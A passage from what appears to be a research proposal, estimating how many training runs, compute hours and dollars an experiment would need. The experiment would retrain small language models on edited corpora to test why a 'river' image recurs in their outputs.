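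If the river remained the most common image in every version, including the one with the shared contexts broken up, both explanations would have failed the test. The filters might have missed something, or the models might tend to use rivers as an image for everything, which the comparison with other topics would show.

### What would it cost?

The seven pairs need only seven kinds of model, because most kinds can be used in more than one pair. Training each kind from six starting points takes 42 runs. Training on each half of the four edited versions of the corpus, again from six starting points, adds 48. Each edited version can cover all the test topics at once, so adding prompts doesn't require more runs.

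Ninety runs is manageable. Chiang and colleagues trained 184 sets of word embeddings in about 1,980 hours on one 48-core machine. Dai and colleagues' design comes to 250 retrained language models, covering 15 constructions, five starting points and up to four kinds of removal.

Their models had about 67 million weights and made 40 passes over 2.4 million sentences. At 25 words per sentence, that is about 2.4 billion words of training. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight per word, which gives about 10¹⁸ calculations per run. A modern graphics processor that manages 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second would take just under three hours per run, or about 250 hours for 90 runs. Small models often run inefficiently on such hardware, so the actual time could be several times longer.

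The experiment would be a better test with models of 410 million weights, the largest size Fehlauer and colleagues compared. Training each model on about 8 billion words would take roughly 55 hours, or about 5,000 hours for all 90. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $10,000, not counting failed runs, preparing the text or paying people to write and label answers.
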